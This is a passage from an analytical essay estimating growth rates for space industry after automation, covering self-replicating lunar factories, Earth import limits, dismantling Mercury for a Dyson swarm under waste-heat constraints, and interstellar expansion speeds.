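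Satellite production could also lag. Forethought points out that nobody yet mass-produces data centre equipment for space, although it expects companies to solve this before launches become cheap enough. David T objected that the cost estimates seemed to undercount the thrusters, guidance systems, laser links and assembly work that satellites also need.

The doubts are persuasive for a world without AGI, where the slow scenario looks closer to a good outcome than to a 10th percentile one. That scenario is more plausible for the first years after automation. Robots could inspect heat shields around the clock and build spare vehicles, but they could not change the weather or the licensing rules.

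### Oil and gas before orbit

Automation might delay the move into space. Forethought suggests that pressure to grow quickly could lead companies to burn oil and gas on Earth first, giving the economy a one-time boost before it expands into orbit.

Binder's growth rates support this idea. An automated economy would grow much more slowly on solar panels and batteries than on today's mix of energy sources, so a company or country that refused to burn fossil fuels would fall behind. But oil would run short before the economy reached five times its current size. On the path described above, it would reach that size a little over seven years after automation. Gas and coal might extend the period of growth on fossil fuels somewhat.

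Cheap fuel on Earth would also make orbit less attractive for computing. Forethought estimates that if launches cost $100 per kilogram, one gigawatt of computing over five years would cost $35.0 billion in orbit and $36.8 billion at the cheapest off-grid site on Earth. Chips account for $25.6 billion of each total. Orbit's 5% saving could easily disappear if automation made power plants on Earth cheaper. If launches cost $50 per kilogram, orbit would save about 18%.

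Data centres would probably still move to space before factories, because they need only sunlight and a way to shed heat, and they send back only data. Most other industry has little reason to move until energy becomes scarce on Earth. A thousandfold expansion of industry would use about a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the planet, and would take about 23 years on the same path.

A late start would delay growth in space hardware output by less than the length of the wait, because the economy would keep growing in the meantime. If the share of the economy going to space began its ten-year, hundredfold rise immediately, output would be 1,300 times today's level after ten years. If the rise began seven years later, output would reach that level after 14 years, a delay of four years.

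## Self-copying factories in space

Factories on Earth buy steel, bearings and chips from other firms, but a factory on the Moon has no suppliers nearby, so it must make each part itself or wait for a rocket to bring it. Its growth therefore depends on two things that matter much less on Earth: the mass of the seed (the first set of machines, which rockets have to deliver) and closure (the share of its own parts that the factory can make from local materials).

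### Where the designers' numbers come from

In the summer of 1980 a NASA study team designed a lunar factory that would build copies of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-tonne seed factory. Robots would dig up soil, chemical plants would extract metals and other materials from it, and the factory would make these into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. After a year of unpacking, the seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year.

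According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), the team chose a seed mass of 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have carried very roughly that much, and partly because it lay between earlier estimates for simpler lunar factories and for a starship's seed. The one-year copying time was a trial value, and neither number came from measuring how fast such machines could work. The estimates of the seed's power needs range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, which suggests how rough the design was.

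Even with the copying time fixed at one year, forecasts depend on when a half-built copy starts contributing to production. If each factory works alone on its own copy, total output in the tenth year is about 51,000 tonnes a year. If new machines join in as soon as they are ready, it is about a million tonnes a year. The second assumption shortens the doubling time from a year to about eight months.

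*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes a much slower system. A 443-tonne seed lands on a moon of a giant planet and grows into a 346,000-tonne factory over 500 years. The factory then takes another 500 years to build and fuel one starship. Without growing first, the seed would need 390,000 years to build the ship.

The seed doubles 9.6 times in 500 years, or once every 52 years. Freitas chose the 500-year period, and the equations give 9.6 doublings for any period. With a 50-year period, the seed would double about every five years, but the machines would have to work about ten times as fast as Freitas assumed.

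*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) summarises Freitas's design as a 500-tonne replicator that takes 500 years to copy itself, largely because fuel accumulates slowly. Freitas himself gives 1,000 years for a full copy, with the first half spent mainly on building the factory. Fuel is a heavy burden in the second half, when the balloons that mine the planet's atmosphere and their tankers make up half the factory's mass. Rare elements are also a heavy burden, because the factory digs 108 tonnes of ore for every kilogram of starship other than fuel, two-thirds of it to obtain molybdenum. A factory making only simple machines would avoid most of that work, so the 52-year figure is a poor guide to lunar industry.

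*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a lunar industry that starts with 7.7 tonnes of machines, too few to copy themselves. People on Earth operate the robots at first. The machines build a cruder second generation, which is 2.5 times as heavy because the first lunar alloys are weak. Later generations add plastics, better metals and electronics, and the sixth makes everything it needs. Rockets land a total of 12 to 41 tonnes over about 20 years. The Moon ends up with 156 tonnes of industry if they land 12 tonnes, and as much as 40,000 if they land 41.

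This industry's growth rate depends largely on how fast its 3D printers work. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026) recalculates the first set's output as 24.5 tonnes of parts a year if each of its eight printers makes half a kilogram an hour and power is available 70% of the time. Commercial printers made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour when Metzger and colleagues wrote. If the printers make 0.1 kilograms an hour, power is available 40% of the time and a fifth of the parts are rejected, output falls to 2.2 tonnes a year. Making the heavier second generation would then take almost nine years instead of nine months. Metzger and colleagues expect casting to be much faster than printing because the factory needs many identical parts.

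| Design | Seed | Doubling time | Basis of the doubling time | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1 year | Trial value | 100% of materials and parts |
| Freitas's probe | 443 tonnes | 52 years | Chosen 500-year growth period | 100% |
| Metzger and colleagues, once self-sufficient | 7.7 tonnes at first | 7.6 months | Assumed tripling every year | Imported electronics at first, 100% by the sixth generation |

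### Why imports soon limit growth

Let M be the factory's mass, λ its growth rate and v the share of new equipment, by mass, that has to come from Earth. Yearly imports are then

I = v × dM/dt = vλM

If v stays the same, imports grow as fast as the factory. The next table is for a 100-tonne seed that doubles every year and imports 5% of each copy. Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one tonne near the lunar poles requires first putting about four tonnes in low Earth orbit.

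| Year | Factory at end of year | Landed from Earth that year | Needed in low Earth orbit | Compared with world launches in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 0.6% |
| 5 | 3,200 tonnes | 80 tonnes | 320 tonnes | 10% |
| 8 | 25,600 tonnes | 640 tonnes | 2,560 tonnes | 80% |
| 10 | 102,400 tonnes | 2,560 tonnes | 10,240 tonnes | 3.2 times |
| 15 | 3.3 million tonnes | 82,000 tonnes | 330,000 tonnes | 100 times |
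| 20 | 105 million tonnes | 2.6 million tonnes | 10.5 million tonnes | 3,300 times |

In the ninth year, the factory would need more mass launched to orbit than the whole world launched in 2025. If launches stayed at the 2025 level and all of them supplied the factory, rockets would land about 800 tonnes a year, enough for 16,000 tonnes of new factory. Growth would drop from 100% to 62% in the ninth year and keep falling, because the factory would add the same mass each year as it got bigger. If launch capacity doubled every three years, the factory would eventually double every three years too, however fast its machines could work. Meeting SpaceX's goal of launching a million tonnes a year to orbit would delay the limit only until the seventeenth year.

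Raising closure also postpones it. Each halving of the imported share allows one more doubling, so cutting the share from 5% to 1% adds 2.3 years at this pace, and cutting it from 5% to 0.1% adds 5.6 years. To keep doubling with a fixed number of launches, the factory would have to halve its imported share every year.

Electronics make up 390 kilograms, or 5%, of Metzger and colleagues' first set. In their plan, the lunar factory makes 90% of its electronics by the third generation, 95% by the fourth and 99% by the fifth. If electronics were the only import and stayed at 5% of the factory's mass, the imported share of that mass would fall to 0.5%, 0.25% and then 0.05%. In their model, launches grow exponentially if the lunar factory never makes its own chips.

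Chips are so light that factories in space could import them from Earth for a long time while making everything else themselves. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. If that ratio held for the whole factory, the mass of imported chips would not exceed the total mass launched in 2025 until the twentieth year. Robots and computers probably contain more chips per tonne, so imports would pass that total sooner.

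Measuring a factory's self-sufficiency by mass also understates its dependence on Earth. Turyshev points out that a factory making 99% of its own mass may still rely completely on Earth for the last 1%, such as seals, catalysts or electronics. If a delivery failed, the factory could stop even with plenty of steel.

### The last few percent

Partial closure is much easier than full closure. Freitas and Zachary cite studies of space manufacturing that found 90–96% closure attainable, with Earth supplying the remaining "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. At 96% closure, rockets would carry 4% of the mass they would otherwise need to.

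The amount of lunar soil a factory must process depends heavily on which elements it uses. Freitas and Zachary calculate that a factory with the mix of 84 elements that American industry uses would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product to obtain every element it needs. The NASA design, with 18 elements, would need 45 kilograms. Either factory could reach 90% closure with 14 kilograms or less, so most of the soil is processed to supply a small share of the product.

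Each machine added to a self-copying factory to make a missing part has parts of its own, which may require still more machines. If each machine requires half a new one on average, a set of 100 grows to 200. If each requires nine-tenths of a new machine, the set grows to 1,000, and if each requires one or more, it grows without end. Industry on Earth makes its own machines, so a complete set is possible, but nobody knows how small one can be.

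Chip plants are the hardest case. The NASA team included one, which Freitas and Merkle list at 7 tonnes and 20 kilowatts. That looks far too light for a plant that makes modern chips, since a single machine that prints the most advanced ones weighs more than 150 tonnes. Metzger and colleagues argue that early lunar chips could be much cruder than Earth's.

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, would avoid chips. In *Researchers Developing Self-Replicating 3D Printers for the Moon*, Ellery calls making solid-state electronics on the Moon virtually impossible and proposes vacuum tubes, which need only nickel, tungsten, glass and an alloy called Kovar. In *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020), Ellery treats 3D-printed electric motors as the key to a self-copying machine, because motors drive almost every other tool. Vacuum tubes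 could control motors but are far too bulky to run AI that replaces workers. A lunar factory could leave that computing on Earth, with a delay of about 2.5 seconds per exchange, but the delay would be far longer for a factory in the asteroid belt.

The Moon may also lack some materials. Metzger and colleagues think polar ice supplies the carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen that lunar soil lacks. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) instead relies on asteroid material to complete the cycle. Even if the ice is enough at first, Metzger and colleagues call it a limited resource and want industry to move to the asteroids as soon as possible.

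Some probes are designed to copy only part of themselves. Borgue and Hein's *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes a spacecraft of under 100 kilograms that copies as much of itself as current and near-term technology allows. If such a probe had to carry the parts it could not make, it could produce only as many copies as it had sets of those parts, so its numbers could not keep doubling.

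### What engineers have tested

Engineers have tested several of the necessary steps separately, mostly on Earth. *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (Ellery, 2025) reports turning simulated lunar highland soil into aluminium wire for 3D printing. Magnets concentrate the aluminium-bearing mineral, hydrochloric acid separates out the aluminium oxide, and an electric current in molten salt at 900°C removes the oxygen. The process also produces the salt it needs, along with silica for glass and insulation.

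In July 2026, a team from NASA and the Houston company Lunar Resources presented a simpler method, which melts the soil and passes a current through it to release the oxygen. *Zapping Moon Dirt With Electricity Could Keep Future Astronauts Breathing* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes this as the first successful mass production of oxygen from simulated lunar soil by that technique. Removing the oxygen leaves metal behind, but usually as a mixture. Turyshev notes that after similar experiments with molten salt, engineers still have to choose alloys and perhaps refine the metal before building with it.

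NASA has also made a material for use on the Moon or Mars from a recyclable plastic that bacteria produce, according to *Under the Microscope* (Bausback, 2026). The material might eventually replace some imported plastic.

There is much less experience on the Moon itself. *Moon Mining* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), finds that nobody has yet demonstrated any technology in an active lunar mining operation. NASA tested a drill there in March 2025, but the vehicle carrying it fell on its side in a crater, which cut the test short. A dust shield and an instrument for analysing soil worked. Asteroid mining is further behind and remains largely conceptual, according to a research paper summarised in Osama's *Space Mining's Big Test May Not Be on an Asteroid at All* (2026).

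Near-term plans aim to reduce deliveries rather than copy factories. In Turyshev's example, a plant of about 123 tonnes, including its power supply, makes 100 tonnes of products a year. Over ten years, it cuts total deliveries from 1,000 tonnes to 419, even with a slow start and some imported materials. Such a plant would provide useful experience, but making structural parts is much easier than making another plant. Turyshev expects broad industrial self-renewal to take several more decades. AGI could shorten the engineering work, though the machines would still need testing in lunar dust and cold.

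### Slower or faster than industry on Earth

The NASA team's doubling time of one year and Metzger and colleagues' doubling time of 7.6 months are close to the figure of about a year for an automated economy using present methods. This agreement is weak evidence because the designers assumed their figures.

A small factory cannot have a separate machine for every job, so it relies on general-purpose ones such as 3D printers, which are slow. Some equipment also has a minimum practical size. Freitas calculated that the starship's seed needed only 111 kilograms of metal-processing robots but allowed 1,000, because smaller ones probably wouldn't work. This excess capacity adds to the mass the factory must copy, but it matters less after a few doublings, when the factory is large enough to use its equipment fully.

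Breakdowns are also harder to deal with. Turyshev considers 20 identical units that each last 30 years on average. The factory needs eight spares to be 99% sure of having enough for five years without deliveries. If it can repair a unit in about five weeks, it needs only one. Local repair therefore saves a lot of imported mass, but the factory must also maintain the repair tools and test equipment.

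The amount of solar power available depends on the site. A solar-powered factory near the lunar equator could run about 40% of the time, compared with 70% on a high polar ridge. In Metzger and colleagues' model, this difference reduces the final size of the industry more than tenfold. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* favours nuclear reactors built from lunar materials. These would run through the night, but making them is another difficult industry that the factory would have to copy. Solar collectors in open space could have almost constant sunlight.

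Other conditions favour a factory in space. It needs no shops or homes, and it can make a few simple products instead of the full range that people buy. While it is small, it can import chips instead of building a chip plant. Construction on the Moon would need few of the local permits that delay projects on Earth, although supply rockets would still need launch licences and countries might dispute mining sites.

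The first copies would probably take longer than a year, given how sensitive Metzger and colleagues' plan is to printer speed and power. Later copies could match or beat the pace of industry on Earth once the factory was large enough to specialise and could make its own electronics.

A rich automated economy could skip many of the slow early doublings by sending a bigger seed. Metzger and colleagues wanted a small one because launches then cost about $10,000 per kilogram. At $50 per kilogram, putting enough mass in low Earth orbit to land a thousand 100-tonne seeds would cost about $20 billion, not counting the machines or the landers. This shipment would take about 2,700 Starship flights and save ten doublings. It could also include more specialised machines, which should make the remaining doublings faster.

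## Taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm

Once factories in space can copy themselves, the largest project they could build around the Sun is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. If a full swarm turned a third of that into useful power, energy use could double nearly 43 times from its present level.

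Freeman Dyson, the physicist who proposed such structures in 1960, expected them to take a long time. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* summarises his reasoning that a civilisation growing by 1% a year needs about 3,000 years to grow a trillionfold. Dyson considered Jupiter as the source of material, but taking it apart would use about 10^37 joules, which the Sun gives off in 800 years. Overcoming Mercury's gravity would take only 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes.

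### Inputs to the 2013 model

The most detailed published timetable comes from Armstrong and Sandberg, who wanted a swarm to power the launch of probes to other galaxies. In their plan, machines mine Mercury, send the material into space and turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury so the machines can lift more material.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Seed | 1 square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury |
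| Efficiency of collectors, including beaming the power back | one-third |
| Share of the delivered energy that lifts material | one-tenth |
| Energy to lift a kilogram at the start | about 9 megajoules |
| Time to make lifted material into collectors and place them | 5 years |
| Usable share of the planet | half |
| Mass of collectors | 3.92 kg per square metre |

The remaining nine-tenths of the energy is used to break down and process rock, or is lost. The collectors' mass per square metre is half of Mercury's mass divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit. This is the most material the planet could supply, and a collector may need less. That much iron would make a sheet half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg call that ample and expect a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by stiffer struts.

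In this model, the last of Mercury leaves the surface after 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the final four years. Since making and placing collectors takes five years, the swarm would be complete after about 36 years.

### Why five years is not the doubling time

The five years is not a doubling time, though readers often take it for one. Growing from one square kilometre to a full sphere at Mercury's distance takes about 55 doublings, which would last about 276 years at five years each. Only six would fit in 31 years.

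The five years is a lag, and the doubling time also depends on how much each collector can lift while newer ones are still in production. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the lifting power from each square metre of collector is

9,000 × 1/3 × 1/10 = 300 watts

At 9 megajoules per kilogram, that lifts about 1,050 kilograms a year. Half is usable, and each new square metre needs 3.92 kilograms:

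1,050 × 1/2 ÷ 3.92 ≈ 134 square metres of new collector per year

A collector therefore supplies enough energy to replace itself in less than three days, but the replacement takes five years to start work. The delay equation used earlier for construction lags on Earth gives the growth rate:

λ = 134 × e^(−5λ)

λ ≈ 0.98 per year

The doubling time is about eight and a half months. At that pace, the material waiting to be made into collectors outweighs the working collectors by more than 130 to one, so less than 1% of the swarm is producing power even when the last rock leaves Mercury.

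In this simple calculation, dismantling Mercury takes about 35 years, allowing for gravity that weakens as the planet shrinks. That is four years longer than the published result, but close enough to support the general timetable. Part of the difference may come from how the two calculations treat the energy needed to lift material, which starts at 9 megajoules per kilogram but averages 5.5. Using the average throughout would shorten the simple estimate to just under 33 years.

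### What moves the date

The table changes one input at a time in the simple version and ignores any limit from heat.

| Change | Doubling time | Time to lift all the material |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 months | 35 years |
| Lag of one year | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| Lag of six months | 6 weeks | 6 years |
| One-tenth of the lifting power | 13.5 months | 59 years |
| Seed 1,000 times larger | 8.5 months | 28 years |
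| Collectors of 1 gram per square metre | 3.4 months | 11 years |

The 31-year total depends most on the five-year lag. Cutting the lag to one year saves 25 years, about as much as making the collectors almost 4,000 times lighter. Cutting lifting power to a tenth adds 24 years. Mistaking the lag for a doubling time also gives wrong answers here. Someone who did so and shortened it to six months would expect the total to fall to three years, but a six-month lag gives about six.

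Armstrong and Sandberg chose five years as a conservative estimate of the time needed to make a collector and put it in place. A fully automated industry would probably need less. Mercury orbits the Sun in 88 days, so placing a collector need not take years, and most of the remaining time is for manufacturing.

However, the model counts only the energy the collectors supply and assumes there are always enough mining robots, launchers and factories to use it. In the simple version, about two-thirds of Mercury leaves in the final year, which means lifting about 7 trillion tonnes every second. The machinery would have to grow along with the collectors, and the slower of the two would limit the overall growth rate. Industry that doubled once a year, roughly Binder's figure for automated production with present methods, would take about 55 years to supply 55 doublings. A one-year lag would give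 its full benefit only if the machines could double every ten weeks, whereas Binder estimates four to eight months for methods that companies already know.

The seed, a square kilometre of collectors at 3.92 kilograms per square metre, would weigh 3,920 tonnes. That is more than the world launched to orbit in 2025, and rockets would have to land it on Mercury along with the first mines and launchers. Starting with a seed a thousand times smaller would add seven years of growth.

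Owners could benefit from the swarm before it was finished, and for most purposes the date when the first 0.1% starts working matters more than the completion date. At an eight-and-a-half-month doubling time, that first 0.1% would be working seven years before the swarm was finished and would supply about 7 billion times as much power as humanity now uses.

### Waste heat on Mercury

By the end of the simple version, collectors are sending Mercury about 9 × 10^23 watts. Mirrors couldn't deliver that much, because no arrangement of them can make a target hotter than the Sun's surface. For a body the size of Mercury, this limits focused sunlight to about 5 × 10^21 watts.

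The model is consistent with the second law of thermodynamics, though some critics have concluded otherwise. The law allows a machine to concentrate some energy if it spreads out enough of the rest. The collectors convert sunlight into electricity, then send the energy on as microwaves or laser light, losing most of it as heat along the way, far from Mercury.

The heat released on Mercury itself is a much stronger objection. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post about the model, works it out from the power that a hot surface can radiate:

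P = σAT⁴

Here A is the surface area, T is the temperature in kelvins and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^−8. If all the Sun's power reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would need to be 97,000 K to radiate it away. The material with the highest known melting point, tantalum hafnium carbide, melts at about 4,000 K, and Mercury's iron and rock melt at around 2,000 K.

At 1,000 K, Mercury's whole surface can radiate 4.2 × 10^18 watts. If the launchers waste as much energy as they put into lifting, as the post assumes, lifting can also use at most 4.2 × 10^18 watts. Supplying the 1.8 × 10^30 joules needed to dismantle the planet would then take about 13,000 years. A surface at 2,000 K radiates 16 times as much, which cuts the time to about 840 years.

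Even these times are too short, because Mercury loses surface area as it shrinks. The energy needed to lift each kilogram falls in the same proportion, so the planet would lose mass at a constant rate, 1.5 × 10^19 kilograms a year at 1,000 K. Taking the whole planet apart would take about 22,000 years at that temperature and 1,400 years at 2,000 K.

In the simple version, growth would reach the 1,000 K limit after about 25 years. Only 0.005% of Mercury would have been removed by then.

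Better launchers would shorten the work, since the time needed is proportional to the energy wasted. Armstrong and Sandberg note that magnetic launchers with superconducting coils could in theory approach perfect efficiency. If the waste were only 1% of the lifting energy, clearing the planet at 1,000 K would take about 220 years. Lifting nearly everything in four years, as the model requires, would mean keeping the waste below 0.02%. But the model's energy budget assigns nine times as much energy to processing and losses as to lifting. If all of that became heat on the surface, clearing the planet would take 200,000 years instead of 22,000.

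Several of the remedies the blog post considers look weak. Machines built from materials that survive 4,000 K would still need almost 90 years to take Mercury apart, and the receivers for beamed power would have to work at that temperature too. Storing heat inside the planet would not help much. Warming all of Mercury by 1,000 K would absorb only about 9% of the waste heat, and heat spreads only about 25 metres through rock in a decade.

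A more promising idea is to throw material a few hundred metres up, where a heavy satellite catches it as it passes. Much of the heat would then appear in the satellite, which could cool in space. Nobody has worked out how large the satellites would have to be to survive the impacts, or how soon they could return for another load.

Armstrong and Sandberg worried about how to cool Mercury's core and suggested that its heat might help power the work, but their timetable includes no limit on temperature. Taking all of Mercury apart in 31 years is not credible without a way to move nearly all the waste heat off the planet.

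### Thinner collectors

A swarm doesn't need all of Mercury, though. The next table shows how much material a full sphere at Mercury's distance would take and how long lifting it would take under the heat limit. It again assumes that the launchers waste as much energy as they put to use. The rows for lighter collectors also assume that machines separate the useful material on the ground before lifting it.

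| Collector | Mass per square metre | Share of Mercury lifted | Time at 1,000 K | Time at 2,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 model | 3,920 g | 100%, half of it waste | 22,000 years | 1,400 years |
| As heavy as Binder's plastic solar film | 100 g | 1.3% | 280 years | 18 years |
| Iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick | 7.9 g | 0.1% | 22 years | 17 months |
| Very light foil | 1 g | 0.01% | 2.8 years | 2 months |

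The lightest foil therefore brings the lifting time back below three years at a temperature some machinery might survive, but this counts only the time spent at the heat limit. Starting from one square kilometre with a five-year lag, growth would take about ten years to reach that limit, and the last collectors would need five more years after lifting ended. The swarm would be complete in about 18 years, or 21 if machines had to lift the waste too. With a one-year lag, it would take six to nine years.

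One gram per square metre is close to the physical minimum, below which sunlight would push a collector away from the Sun. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (Pinault, Lacki and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum at about 0.8 grams per square metre. The paper estimates how light a swarm could be in order to study whether dust from ruined alien swarms might have reached the Moon. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, its lightest swarm would have a mass of about 2 × 10^20 kilograms. A swarm closer in would need less material, because the sphere is smaller and the minimum mass per square metre is the same.

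That minimum is for a surface that absorbs light. A mirror facing the Sun gets twice the push because it reflects the light, so it must weigh at least 1.5 grams per square metre. Sandberg's *Dyson Sphere FAQ* describes collectors that use this push to hover above the Sun instead of orbiting it. The FAQ gives 0.78 grams per square metre for a perfectly reflecting collector, but its formula counts only the push on an absorbing surface.

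Engineers have not made working collectors as light as 1 gram per square metre. According to *Dyson sphere*, an archived encyclopedia article, the lightest carbon-fibre material for solar sails weighs 3 grams per square metre before it carries anything. A power station would also need equipment to convert the light, transmit the power, steer and shed heat. Using thin mirrors to focus sunlight on a few heavy engines would ease the problem, because most of the area would be plain foil. But the engines' mass would count towards the total, and nobody has published a complete design that light.

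Collectors would also get in each other's way. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives a formula for satellites that avoid collisions but not each other's shadows. If their total area is τ times that of a sphere at their distance, they catch a share of the sunlight equal to

1 − e^(−τ)

Collectors with a total area equal to the sphere's would catch only 63% of the sunlight because some would overlap. Catching 95% would take three times the area, or 1.6 more doublings. Mercury could not supply the extra material at 3.92 kilograms per square metre, but at 1 gram per square metre the larger swarm would need only 0.04% of the planet. Carefully coordinating the collectors' orbits could reduce the overlap.

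### Asteroids instead of Mercury

If the swarm is light enough, builders could mine asteroids instead of Mercury. The asteroid belt contains about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, so a swarm of collectors weighing 1 gram per square metre at Mercury's distance from the Sun would use about 2% of it. Since the 2013 paper, Sandberg has come to prefer this approach, with light foil collectors and mines spread over many asteroids. It would need only the largest asteroids, and Sandberg expects it to make heat easier to manage.

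Waste heat slows the disassembly of small bodies much less. The energy needed to take apart a body of a given density rises with the fifth power of its radius, while its surface area rises only with the square, so the time needed at a fixed temperature rises with the cube. A body as dense as Mercury with a tenth of its radius would take about 22 years at 1,000 K, compared with 22,000 for Mercury. Real asteroids are usually less dense, which shortens the time further, and many could be mined at once.

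Breaking rock into its elements also takes energy, roughly 10 megajoules per kilogram wherever it happens, which is more than it takes to lift the same rock off Mercury. For the 1-gram swarm, doing this over three years would take about 4 × 10^18 watts. If all that power became heat, radiators at 1,000 K would need an area of some 40 million square kilometres, about a quarter of the Earth's land area but only a billionth of the swarm's area. Factories in open space could build such radiators, while machines on a planet would have to share its surface.

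Sunlight in the asteroid belt is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury, and deliveries between asteroids could take months or years, which would lengthen the lag that matters most. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests that collectors built in the belt could use sunlight to sail inward. They could then send power back to the mines in the belt, though over a much greater distance than collectors orbiting near Mercury would have to send it to mines on the planet.

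Using both Mercury and the asteroids might be faster than using either alone. Machines could start on Mercury, where sunlight is strong, and move on to asteroids once Mercury was too hot for them to lift material any faster. At the 1,000 K limit, Mercury could still supply 1.5 × 10^19 kilograms a year, about a third of the mass of the lightest swarm.

### Other timelines

Published estimates of how long taking Mercury apart would take range from a few years to many millennia, mostly because they assume different doubling times and treat heat differently. *How to Build a Dyson Swarm* describes a plan from a 2012 lecture by Armstrong, in which self-copying robots would use about half of Mercury over roughly fifty years.

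A much faster estimate, from an online discussion of the model, starts with a million tonnes of machines on Mercury that double every month. Their mass would match the planet's after 48 doublings, or four years. The estimate ignores heat, as the person who made it acknowledged. For a 1-gram swarm, the same machines would reach the 1,000 K limit after about two and a half years and finish lifting after a little over five.

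In an FAQ written before the Mercury model, Sandberg expects self-copying machines to convert the asteroid belt and small moons into habitats within a few years. Larger planets would take 10 to 1,000 times longer, depending on how much energy the builders used. He doesn't derive these times, but the difference between asteroids and planets is consistent with the heat calculation.

*Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* gives one of the slower estimates, arguing that building a swarm would take at least several centuries, and more likely many millennia, even with machines that can assemble things atom by atom. One reason is that breaking all of Mercury's rock into elements, at 10 megajoules per kilogram, would take about 600,000 years using the sunlight that falls on the planet. This counts against machines that rely only on the sunlight around them, but a growing swarm removes the limit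 by catching light that would otherwise miss the planet.

The post's second reason is that materials are unevenly distributed. A tiny machine made of carbon and nitrogen couldn't copy itself on a plain of silicon and oxygen, so it would need roads, transport and central factories. This too is a better argument against tiny self-copying machines than against a Dyson swarm, since the 2013 model already relies on factories and launchers. In a later comment, the post's author calls waste heat the biggest obstacle to dismantling even Mercury within centuries. That objection applies to dismantling the whole planet, but not to building a swarm from a ten-thousandth of it.

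| Estimate | Material | Time | Limit from heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly doubling from a million tonnes | All of Mercury | 4 years | None |
| Sandberg | Asteroids and small moons | A few years | Not calculated |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | All of Mercury, half of it usable | 31 years | None |
| Armstrong's 2012 lecture | Half of Mercury | About 50 years | Not stated |
| *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* | Planets | Centuries to many millennia | Main obstacle |

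None of these estimates includes the time needed to develop the machines. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says people debate at length how capable AI will become, while almost nobody works out how hard a Dyson sphere would be to develop. It calls Armstrong and Sandberg's work a striking example of exploratory engineering, which checks whether a future technology fits known physics and could plausibly be built. Such work can show that a project is possible without showing when it could begin.

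On the forecasting site Metaculus, 46 forecasters together put the chance at 0.3% for the question *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024). This is weak evidence of how long construction would take, since the forecast also depends on whether anyone would want a swarm so soon.

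## Expansion beyond the solar system

A civilisation that uses all of the Sun's output can keep growing only by sending machines to other stars. Expansion is replication-limited while its pace depends on how fast machines copy themselves. It becomes speed-limited once machines have filled every place that probes have reached, because further growth then depends on how fast probes travel.

### When travel becomes the limit

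If probes spread in all directions at speed v, the volume they have reached after t years is

V = (4/3)πv³t³

and its growth rate is

(dV/dt) / V = 3 / t

This rate falls as time passes, whatever the speed. Machines that copy themselves at a steady rate λ start to outgrow the new territory when 3/t falls to λ, which happens at

t = 3 / λ ≈ 4.3 doubling times

If output doubles every year, 4.32 doublings take about 4.3 years, about as long as light takes to reach the nearest star. If it doubles every 500 years, they take about 2,160 years. Foresight Institute's *the cassandra prophecy population problem* quotes Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* on the general point that steady expansion opens up resources in proportion to the cube of time, and exponential growth outruns cubic growth as easily as linear growth.

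In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975), the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner applied the rule to people, crediting it to a remark by Frank Drake. A population growing by 2% a year would have to expand at the speed of light once it had spread 150 light-years from home. Von Hoerner estimated that there were 30,000 habitable planets within that distance and that people would fill them in 500 years. The planet count looks too high, because he used the number of cubic parsecs in the sphere (a parsec is 3.26 light-years) as the number of stars. At the paper's own density of 0.06 stars per cubic parsec, there would be about 1,900 habitable planets, and people would fill them in about 380 years.

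Even the corrected figure is much longer than the 150 years that 3/λ gives, because the population starts with a large stock of empty planets. The formula therefore gives the earliest possible date for the switch. If industry doubled every year from today's level, it would take 43 years to use a full Dyson swarm. By then, probes launched at the start and travelling at the speed of light would have passed several hundred stars, and filling the systems in reach would take about ten more doublings. Travel would become the limit after about 53 years, or about 50 if the probes flew at half the speed of light.

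From then on, each doubling takes longer than the last. The volume the probes have reached grows with the cube of the time since they left, so it doubles when that time increases by about 26% (1.26³ ≈ 2). A century after the probes leave, the next doubling takes 26 years, and after 10,000 years it takes 2,600.

### How fast a frontier moves

So far the probes have never stopped. If each one has to settle at a star and build its successors, the frontier moves more slowly than the ships do. Let d be the distance between stops, v the speed of the ships and T the copying time, meaning everything that happens between landing and the next launch. The frontier's speed is

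u = d / (d/v + T)

At half the speed of light, a hop of 5 light-years takes 10 years. Adding one year for copying makes the cycle 11 years, so the frontier moves at 5/11, or about 0.45, of light speed. The table gives the frontier's speed for other cases, as a fraction of light speed.

| Ship speed | Hop | Copying takes 1 year | 30 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 5 light-years | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.009 |
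| 0.5 | 5 light-years | 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.01 |
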